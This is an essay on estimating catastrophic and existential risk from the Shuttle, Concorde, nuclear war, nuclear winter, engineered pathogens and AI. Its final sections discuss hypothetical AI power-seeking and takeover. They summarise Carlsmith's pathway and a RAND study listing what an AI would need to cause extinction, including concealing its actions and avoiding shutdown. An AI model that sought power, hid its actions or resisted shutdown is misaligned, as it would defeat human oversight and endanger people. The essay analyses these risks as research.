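The Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

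NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the engineers' estimate of 1 loss in 100 flights was right, the chance of losing at least two was 39 percent, compared with about one in a million under management's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

Before the Challenger accident, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. That record was 79 percent likely if the risk of losing a flight was 1 in 100, and almost certain if it was 1 in 100,000, so it was only slight evidence for management's lower estimate. Laplace's rule would have put the chance of losing the next flight at 1 in 26.

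Earlier solid-fuel rockets also provided a reference class, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two such rockets as boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials treated the need for a safe vehicle as evidence that they had one, replying that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0".

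The boosters did somewhat better than Feynman feared, with one fatal failure in 270 uses. His reference class gave about the right total risk, but the second Shuttle was lost for a different reason. Some of the more pessimistic estimates also look too high. An independent engineer put the risk from the main engines at 1 or 2 in 100, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, but no Shuttle was lost to an engine failure. If the risk had been 2 in 100 per flight, the chance of no such loss would have been about 7 percent.

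### Damage as proof of safety

On some flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it one radius deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but the crack shows that the design has failed. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage was worse on some flights than others. NASA had a formula to predict erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice or half the predicted value.

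He found a similar problem with cracks in the engines' turbine blades. The US aviation regulator counted a crack as a failure, because a blade takes time to go from cracking to breaking. Some people at NASA argued that only a complete fracture should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An analyst who used their definition would have left the close calls out of her data.

The second loss followed the same pattern. In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing as the Shuttle returned to Earth on 1 February, and the crew of seven died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on six earlier flights, most recently in October 2002. Because those flights had landed safely, managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance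 issue. But six safe landings were weak evidence that foam loss was harmless, because even if each loss had carried a 10 percent chance of destroying the Shuttle, there would have been a 53 percent chance of all six flights landing safely.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) tested this habit in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure by luck in a third. The lucky manager's ratings were much closer to the successful manager's than to those of the manager whose mission failed.

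In another experiment, people operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive it through a storm. All of them knew the odds of damage, but those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that a lucky escape makes the same stated probability feel less dangerous.

But in later experiments with Matthew Cronin, they found that a near miss with a hurricane made people more cautious if the description stressed how close the disaster had come. A close call can therefore bias an analyst in either direction, depending on whether she reads about the safeguard that worked or the harm that nearly followed. The participants made hypothetical choices, but the Shuttle managers made the same mistake when lives were at stake.

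### Concorde before July 2000

A month before Concorde's crash, an analyst could have estimated the risk either from its crash-free record or from its burst tyres and pierced fuel tanks. Hellman gives rates but no counts, so suppose, in round numbers, that Concordes had made 80,000 flights, with 60 tyre failures and six pierced tanks.

From the survival record alone, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 80,000 chance of a fatal crash on Concorde's next flight, with a 95 percent upper bound of 1 in 27,000. If the true risk per flight was 1 in a million, a reasonable illustrative figure for an ordinary jet, the chance of 80,000 flights without a fatal crash was 92 percent. At ten times that risk, it was still 45 percent. So the perfect record was not enough to show that Concorde was safer than other airliners, or even as safe.

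The analyst would next have looked at the six cases of a pierced tank, about one in every 13,000 flights. None had led to a catastrophic fire, but even if one in ten such cases did, there would be a 53 percent chance of seeing none in six. If she took the one-in-ten rate from data on other aircraft and assumed that half of such fires would bring the aircraft down, she would estimate the risk from this pathway alone at about 1 in 270,000 per flight. That is nearly four times the illustrative risk for an ordinary jet from all causes.

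The last two steps are guesses, and changing either could make the result several times higher or lower. The analyst could still have seen that the tyres needed attention without settling those figures, though she would have had to decide how urgently. In 1998, engineers listed 152 problems with Concorde's engines and considered 55 of them significant risks. The tyre failures stood out because several had already pierced a fuel tank. After the crash, engineers fitted stronger tyres and lined the tanks, which they could have done earlier.

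### What carries over to nuclear deterrence

In all three cases the upper bound from the survival record held, but Laplace's rule overestimated the rate for reactors and probably for the Shuttle. People made a serious mistake when they took a run of safe outcomes as proof that the risk was close to zero.

The low pathway estimates went far beyond what experience could support. WASH-1400 estimated an average interval between accidents of 100 times the reactor-years its reactors had run. NASA's managers estimated one loss per about 4,000 times the number of flights the Shuttle had made before Challenger. An estimate this low can still be right, but it depends almost entirely on the model's list of pathways and its assumptions about shared causes. Even the best models have gaps. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the Commission's models had missed 30 percent of the notable precursors at American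 plants between 2000 and 2010.

Precursor analysis did better at finding faults than at giving an overall rate, and its success depended on conditions that nuclear deterrence lacks. The world's reactors add about 450 reactor-years of experience every calendar year, according to Visualizing Energy, and many share similar designs. Nuclear deterrence adds one year of experience, and each crisis has different leaders and stakes. Hellman points out that a cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises vary continuously in severity, and it is often hard to say which of two crises was more dangerous.

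American law requires nuclear plants to report faults, and inspectors work permanently at every site, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". The programme still runs, and Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports for 2024, of which analysts studied 24 as possible precursors. Nuclear-armed states, by contrast, have strong reasons to hide their close calls.

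Few people try to damage reactors and aircraft, either. Bennett notes that studying close calls has made flying and anaesthesia much safer, but that deliberate harm in those fields is rare or mostly preventable. A rival government, unlike a worn tyre, may respond to a new safeguard by looking for a way around it, or may make a crisis look more dangerous than it is to win a concession.

Reactor analysts also had actual accidents to check their estimates against. Even with those accidents and thousands of reports, their two best-known estimates differed by a factor of 46. Analysts of nuclear war have neither advantage, so their errors could easily be larger. The risk of nuclear war may be as low as 1 in 10,000 a year, and Laplace's rule may be too pessimistic about it, just as it was about reactors. But supporting that figure takes evidence about how crises end, and no model of how they end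 has yet been tested against a nuclear war.

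## Estimating the step from disaster to extinction

Most estimates of nuclear risk cover only the chance that a war breaks out. To estimate existential risk, an analyst has to multiply that figure by the chance that a nuclear war ends in existential catastrophe. The table does this for a 1 percent annual chance of war, which compounds to 63 percent over a century.

| Chance that a nuclear war ends in existential catastrophe | Existential risk over a century |
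|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.006% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 6% |

Doubling the rate of war to 2 percent a year would raise the chance of war within a century only to 86 percent, and the existential risk by little more than a third. Researchers' estimates of the chance that such a war would lead to extinction differ by far more than that. They can estimate it by extrapolating from the sizes of past disasters, or by tracing the consequences of a war from the fires to the famine and beyond.

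### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* takes death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divides each by the world population at the time. It estimates that catastrophes killing at least 1 percent of humanity occur at a rate of about 2 percent a year, based on 11 events since 1500. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 4 percent a year.

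He also found that the frequency of these events falls roughly as 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of humanity killed. Events that kill at least 10 percent should therefore be a tenth as frequent as those that kill at least 1 percent, with a chance of 0.2 percent a year, or once every five centuries.

Extending the law to *r* = 100 percent gives an extinction rate of 0.02 percent a year, or 1 in 5,000. That is nearly three times the rate of 1 in 14,000 a year that humanity's 200,000-year survival record almost rules out. At 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 10¹⁷.

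We may learn little from the long record about great wars and fast-moving epidemics, which need states, cities and travel, so the law might hold now even though it did not hold in the Stone Age. But no event near the top of the scale supports it. Steinhardt mentions one prehistoric candidate, the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, which he says may have cut the human population by 97 percent. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites more recent evidence that Toba probably did not come close to wiping humans out.

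There are also reasons to expect the law to fail before it reaches 100 percent. It ignores the size of the population, so half of its "extinctions" are events that would have killed at least twice as many people as exist. Many disasters also weaken as they grow. Steinhardt explains that a pathogen that kills too many of its hosts runs out of new ones, and that predators usually starve before they have eaten the last of their prey. The exceptions are pathogens that can live in another species and predators with a varied diet. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity may still be unable to reach people on remote islands.

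Even if a law like this does hold all the way up, the data are too sparse to determine its slope precisely. Suppose frequency falls as 1/rᵃ, where *a* = 1 gives Steinhardt's law. His full list, which includes events before 1500, has 17 entries, enough to estimate *a* only to within about 0.5 either way.

| Value of *a* | Extinction rate per year | Chance of surviving 200,000 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
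| 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10¹⁷⁴ |
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 1.5 | 1 in 50,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 in 500,000 | 67% |

The first three rows fit the disasters about equally well, but their estimates differ by a factor of 100. The law also fails at the lower end, where it predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1 percent of humanity, but Steinhardt finds only 0.08. Historians may have missed some of the smaller events, or the sizes may follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Such a distribution falls off ever more steeply at the top, and would make extinction much less likely than any row of the table suggests.

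### How large wars get

The same problem arises for wars alone. Aaron Clauset studied wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that their frequency falls roughly with the square root of the number of battle deaths. A war ten times as deadly is therefore about 30 percent as frequent, compared with 10 percent under the 1/r law. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied wars from the past 2,000 years and found so many very large ones that a simple power law would give the average war an infinite death toll. They avoided this result by capping the toll at the world population.

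Researchers also disagree about whether war has become less dangerous. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that it has. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be told apart from a lucky run. Cirillo and Taleb found no decline, and Bear Braumoeller, in his book *Only the Dead*, found none in how deadly wars become once they begin. Steinhardt counts five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second. This is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because if each of the six wars had been equally likely to fall in either half, at least five would have fallen in the first half 11 percent of the time.

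I would put little weight on either side's curve when estimating the chance that a disaster leads to extinction, because the causes of death in the wars in these data ended with the fighting or soon after. A nuclear war might kill the most people through failed harvests in countries that took no part in it, which no past war has done.

### From warheads to famine

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, divides the path from war to its effects on society into six stages: the weapons used, the fires, the rise of the smoke, the change in climate, the damage to ecosystems and the human response. The later stages depend heavily on how high the smoke rises. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further.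 It can stay up for years, causing a nuclear winter in which the ground below is dark, dry and cold.

*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) summarises the best-known attempt to follow this path as far as the food supply. Xia, Robock and colleagues published that calculation in 2022. It combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock, and used the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion. The table gives three of its cases.

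| War | Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere | Fall in crop calories | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 5 million tonnes | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 | 47 million tonnes | up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 150 million tonnes | about 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

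In the largest case, the average temperature over cropland falls by almost 15°C within two years. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age.

Other crop models give broadly similar results. Robock and colleagues cite a comparison of several models in which 5 million tonnes of soot cut harvests of the main grains and soybeans by about 12 percent in the first year. A study of maize alone, reported by PreventionWeb, found that harvests would fall by 7 percent after a regional war and 80 percent after a global one. In 2026, a team led from the University of Exeter simulated a regional nuclear war in eastern Europe and found that it would disrupt the climate for years.

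These studies mostly start with a given amount of soot already high in the atmosphere, so their agreement is little evidence that a war would put it there. The National Academies consider the climate models relatively robust, and the understanding of fires, ecosystems and human behaviour much weaker. Their review also uses smaller wars, with at most 2,000 warheads, because it assumes that states would hold back half their stockpiles. If soot rose in proportion to warheads, 2,000 warheads would produce 68 million tonnes instead of 150 million. The true figure could be higher if attackers hit the largest cities first, or lower if they aimed mainly at missile silos.

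### The dispute over soot

In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the smaller war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement with the university groups to the amount of soot and the kind of fire. A firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, can drive smoke much higher than a fire that spreads along a front. Atomic bombing started a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki.

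Robock and others replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had stopped the simulation too early, and had left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the team ran further simulations with different amounts of fuel and said that its wind speed, 2.4 metres a second, was low enough for a firestorm. It accepted that the heat from condensation needed more work. That objection seems to me the most damaging of the four, because the heat lifts the plume, and in later simulations moist plumes carried much more soot to great heights.

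Nobody has observed a fire on the necessary scale. Smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires and the 2019–2020 Australian wildfires reached the stratosphere and stayed there for months, which supports part of the theory. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and the smallest war in the table would need to send up 250 times as much.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. He thinks institutional interests help explain the split. They may, but many of the researchers who predict severe cooling want fewer nuclear weapons, which could also influence their views. The split is also less clear than he suggests. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* came from Lawrence Livermore,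 one of the weapons laboratories. The study simulated individual fire plumes and fed the resulting soot into a climate model, and Robock and colleagues list it among those with results similar to their own.

The 2025 review did not settle the matter. Robock and colleagues read it as confirming that smoke in the stratosphere would cause a nuclear winter, and say the remaining question is how to model the consequences better. Ross reports that the review found too many uncertainties to determine the effects of any given war, and largely avoided saying which studies were more credible. Both descriptions are fair, since Robock and colleagues address what soot would do in the stratosphere, while Ross's account also covers how much would get there. The review included no new modeling. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

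### What people would do about food

In their latest account, Robock and colleagues estimate that famine would kill about 6 billion people after a war between the United States and Russia. They assume that international trade stops, that people eat half the livestock in the first year and half of the animals' feed goes to humans, and that nobody wastes food. They also assume that each country gives as many people as it can enough food for normal activity and gives the rest nothing.

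These assumptions matter a great deal in the middle of the range. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the table shows 2.5 billion people without food. In the same calculation, everyone would have enough food if countries shared it equally, stopped wasting it and ate all the crops now grown for animals. The difference between 2.5 billion deaths and none therefore depends entirely on what people do, though governments that had just been through a nuclear war would be unlikely to manage all three changes.

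With 150 million tonnes, sharing would not be enough, and people would need food that does not depend on normal harvests. Researchers have proposed seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from wood and protein from bacteria fed on gas, none of which the 2022 calculation includes. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for this case, but lists the state of industry, energy and trade after the war as major uncertainties, and factories that turn wood into sugar need electricity.

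Other omissions make the famine figures too low. Robock and colleagues note that the estimates exclude losses of fertiliser, seeds, transport, labour and social order, as well as radioactive fallout and the extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer. Some of these effects may be minor next to the famine. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a regional war would cause thousands of additional skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. The loss of fertiliser and transport could be far more serious, because it would cut harvests in countries that escaped the worst of the cold.

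### The last survivors

Even the worst case in the table leaves about 1.4 billion people with food. Australia does unusually well in the simulations because its wheat harvest would fall little, and New Zealand would also lose less than most countries. So the model does not predict extinction, and any risk of it has to come from something the model leaves out.

Scouras lists nuclear winter as the last in a series of supposed routes to extinction. In 1942, physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that this was virtually impossible. In the 1950s, people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, and in the 1970s, that the loss of the ozone layer would make it deadly to go outdoors. Both fears shrank as scientists learned more. These three failed predictions are a reason to be cautious about nuclear winter, but they are weak evidence against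 it because each involved different physics.

A comparison with asteroids supports his view more directly. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, some scholars think groups of humans would survive an impact like the one 66 million years ago, although others think it could cause extinction. One simulation of that impact assumed 15 billion tonnes of soot, 100 times as much as the largest nuclear case, so anyone who expects survivors after such an impact should also expect them after a nuclear winter.

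ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it unlikely that nuclear war would cause extinction directly, but thinks it would badly weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. Survivors with little medicine and no working governments might then face an epidemic or another war. They might also survive indefinitely without rebuilding an advanced civilisation, which would still be an existential catastrophe. There is little evidence about whether they would recover, because past societies that recovered from collapse had neighbours that had not collapsed, and none depended on worldwide industry.

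A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this last step. Suppose that 30 percent of nuclear wars become large exchanges, that 30 percent of those put more than 100 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and that 1 percent of the resulting famines end in extinction or permanent collapse. The chance that a nuclear war ends in existential catastrophe is then 0.09 percent, or about 1 in 1,100. Someone who doubts the soot models might lower the second figure to 10 percent, and someone who trusts them might raise it to 90 percent, so the answer could range ninefold, from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 370. But the third figure could reasonably be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, a thousandfold range, so settling the dispute over soot would leave most of the uncertainty.

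### Forecasts of extinction

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. It defined a nuclear catastrophe as one that killed at least a tenth of humanity, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The last column divides one median by the other, which gives only a rough idea of what a typical participant believed.

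| Group | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | Implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Specialists | 8% | 0.55% | 1 in 15 |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and by a factor of more than seven for nuclear extinction, so they disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. Ten of 161 forecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction at exactly zero. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and no forecaster could ever be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. The 2024 Open Nuclear Network study covered nuclear catastrophe by 2045, so it does not update these figures.

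Comparing the forecasts with estimates that start from any nuclear war also requires a figure for the chance of war. If that chance is 1 percent a year, it comes to 54 percent by 2100. The specialists' figure then implies that about 1 nuclear war in 100 would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' figure implies about 1 in 730. Many of the superforecasters probably thought war was less likely than that, which would make their conditional chance higher. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile* implies a chance lower than either, between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000, even though it also counts permanent collapse. With a 63 percent chance of war in a century, this full range of conditional chances gives an existential risk between about 0.01 and 0.6 percent.

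## Estimating risks with little or no record: engineered pathogens and AI

Analysts of nuclear war can draw on 81 years of history, dozens of close calls and the bombing of two cities. No one is known to have started a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, and AI systems that can act on their own for days at a time are very new. Analysts can still use both methods to estimate these risks, but they have to guess many of the numbers.

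### Three ways to estimate extinction from bioweapons

Known biological attacks have been tiny compared with an existential catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. Only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five people. The paper also counts 18 occasions between 1915 and 2000 on which states used biological weapons or may have done so. The deadliest attack in its data, by Japan in China, started an outbreak that killed about 30,000 people.

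They then estimated the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens in three ways, applying the third to both terrorism and war.

| Method | Main inputs | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Median opinion at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes | 2% |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.016 to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year; 1 in 10,000 pandemics is existential | 0.00016 to 0.008% |
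| Power law for terrorism | One attack a year; a tenth of those killing over 5 billion people end in extinction | 0.014% |
| Power law for war | One war every two years; a tenth of the largest are biological, and a tenth of those end in extinction | 0.005% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest.

The second method starts from a risk study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens would start a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that three-quarters of such research takes place outside the United States. Their last input, the 1 in 10,000, is by their own account somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen 1 in 100 instead, the result would have been 0.016 to 0.8 percent over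 a century. The top of that range is not far below the survey's 2 percent, so much of the gap between the two estimates comes from this one guess.

The third method extrapolates from small attacks to enormous ones. In the terrorism data, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people falls roughly as 1/√x, so an attack has a 1 in 71,000 chance of killing at least 5 billion. Changing the exponent on *x* from 0.5 (the square root) to 0.4 would make the final risk about nine times as high, and changing it to 0.6 would make it about a ninth as high. The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 recorded incidents killed anybody. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the century risk from terrorism to about 0.0003 percent.

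The survey was also broader in scope, because its participants could consider future technology, while the other two methods assume that the future will resemble the past. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical models leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that would let many more people build advanced bioweapons. The low figures are therefore weak evidence against the survey's 2 percent. The survey itself is also weak evidence, because people who attend a conference on global catastrophes may worry about them more than other specialists do, and nobody had tested how accurate their probabilities were.

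### What laboratory escapes can show

A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory completes the first steps of a pathway to a pandemic, and there have been enough escapes to estimate how often they happen. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell and colleagues (2024) found published reports of 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and of 16 escapes, or about 0.7 reported escapes a year. The true number is probably higher, since many accidents never reach a journal or a newspaper.

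None of the 16 escapes started a pandemic, leaving aside the disputed origin of Covid-19. Laplace's rule would give the next escape a 1 in 18 chance of starting one, which works out to about 4 percent a year. This is almost certainly too high, because several of the escapes involved anthrax, which rarely spreads between people, or foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock. Those escapes were safety failures, but they didn't test whether an escape becomes a pandemic.

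The 1977 influenza outbreak is more useful. The H1N1 strain had disappeared from humans in 1957. When it returned 20 years later, it was genetically almost identical to viruses from around 1950. A virus that had kept spreading would have mutated far more, so many virologists think it came from stored samples, through either a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It spread around the world and, by one common estimate, killed about 700,000 people.

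If they are right, research or vaccine work has started one pandemic in the 81 years since 1945, a rate of 1.2 percent a year. This is slightly above the range Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for pandemics from research. But the 1977 virus was a natural strain, and laboratory safety has improved since then, so the rate for modern research could be well below 1.2 percent.

Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk from experiments that make influenza more dangerous, which differ by a factor of more than ten million. One came from Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted tighter limits on the experiments, and the other from Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had carried them out. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then gets out. Fouchier argued that older accident data overstate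 the danger because safety standards have risen. The reported escapes can help to estimate the risk at an average laboratory, but they are of little use for estimating it at the most secure ones.

No escape has tested the later steps either. The 1977 pandemic killed about one person in 6,000. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach isolated communities, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure. Small populations have suffered near-total losses. European diseases killed 98 percent of the Western Abenaki in North America, and introduced disease contributed to the extinction of a species of rat on Christmas Island. But humanity, unlike a village or an island, has distant populations that could survive. A better count of escapes would therefore improve the estimate of how likely pandemics are, but it would not show whether 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 of them would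 be existential.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

There are no smaller AI disasters from which to extrapolate. Beard and colleagues reviewed published estimates of existential hazards in 2020 and found that every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion. An analyst can still organise opinions into a pathway. Carlsmith (2022) does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimating the probability of each of six conditions on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold.

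| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands its situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
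| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith first circulated the estimate in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. Small revisions can produce a change of that size, because raising each of the first five figures by about a seventh is enough to double the product. Progress in AI capability alone would raise the total less. If the first condition were certain, the total would be 7.9 percent, and if the second were certain too, it would be 9.9 percent. The other four conditions concern how AI systems behave and whether people can stop them.

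Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of so many steps biases the estimate downwards, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100 percent. The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice, and splitting a step often changes the estimate in practice, though it shouldn't. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which examines a closely related argument, treats an AI system's awareness of its own situation as a separate claim, whereas Carlsmith makes it part of his first condition.

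The usual reply is that the bias comes from careless estimates rather than from multiplication. If all six conditions are necessary, a modest total may be correct, and Carlsmith was willing to put one step at 95 percent. One check is to estimate several steps together, as Hellman later did for a Cuban crisis. For example, Carlsmith's last four figures imply a 9.9 percent chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is possible and people have strong reasons to use it. Someone who would directly estimate that chance at 30 percent has to revise either that estimate or one of the steps.

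Even a correct product would cover only one pathway. Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, for example, so his figure is not an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

### What an AI would need to kill everyone

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 RAND study he led on the last part of the pathway, how AI could physically cause human extinction. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to find one involving nuclear war, disease or climate change.

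They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 that exist. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a very large release of much more potent industrial gases might not. They thought a pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, although communities that isolated themselves would make that much harder. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the Earth.

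In all these scenarios, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and conceal its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. These are not independent, since an AI capable of taking over weapons or chemical plants unnoticed would probably also be good at persuading people. Multiplying their separate probabilities could therefore greatly understate the risk. The RAND team did not attempt this calculation because it doubted that such forecasts were useful for policy.

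Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that once people had permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it needed to find the last survivors. This is a good reply to the argument from isolated communities, but it assumes that people have already lost control. Carlsmith gives that step only a 40 percent chance even if the first four conditions hold.

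Permanent loss of control could also be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. The RAND team excluded such outcomes, so its findings have little bearing on Carlsmith's total.

### Which past events resemble AI?

The record of harmless technologies favours a low estimate for AI, but in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* Steinhardt recommends a narrower reference class of things that replicate or coordinate. Epidemics come from organisms that copy themselves and adapt, and wars from groups of people who seek resources or power. AI can copy itself and adapt to new data, and developers might train it to coordinate in far larger groups than humans evolved to live in.

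Nine of the 17 events on his list of the worst historical catastrophes were epidemics or wars, so this class contains catastrophes, unlike the class of all technologies. But calculating a frequency also requires a denominator. Countless microbes and human groups have never caused a catastrophe, and nobody knows how many of them to count.

The spread of humans provides a closer comparison. About 34 percent of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4 percent expected at the normal rate. Steinhardt follows a review that attributes the extinctions mainly to humans, with climate change as an important contributor. Humans were an unfamiliar predator that could cooperate, use tools and switch to other food when one kind of prey became rare.

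From the same extinctions, an analyst could estimate that a species has about a one in three chance of dying out after it meets a more capable competitor or, by spreading the losses over 40,000 years, that it has about a 0.1 percent chance of dying out per century. The first figure is more than 300 times the second, and the data do not show whether to count encounters or centuries. The comparison also starts from an episode known for its extinctions, and mammals in Africa, which had evolved alongside humans, fared much better. None of these classes supplies a frequency for AI, so the ten percentage points that Steinhardt adds for AI are a personal judgement.

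### A study of disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up to the institute's 2022 tournament. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. All the concerned participants were specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They discussed their reasons and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds.

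| Group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% | 40% |
| Sceptical | 0.12% | 30% |

The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the concerned group is not typical even of specialists. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

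Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions they found for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to a question like this to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from beliefs that the participants already held, and evidence that both groups accept would not necessarily bring their estimates closer. Suppose both groups saw evidence that was ten times as likely in a world where AI causes an existential catastrophe as in one where it doesn't. The sceptics would go from 0.12 to 1.2 percent and the concerned group from 20 to 71 percent, so the gap in percentage points would more than triple. To reach 20 percent, the sceptics would need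 evidence about 200 times as likely in a world with such a catastrophe as in one without.

Over 1,000 years the two groups nearly agree. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, which shows that some sceptics take the long-term danger seriously. The long-term question is broader, because it also covers a major fall in population or very low well-being. At a constant rate, the sceptics' 30 percent over 1,000 years would mean 2.7 percent by 2100, more than 20 times their figure for existential catastrophe. They must expect most of the danger to come later, or most of the bad outcomes to fall short of existential catastrophe.

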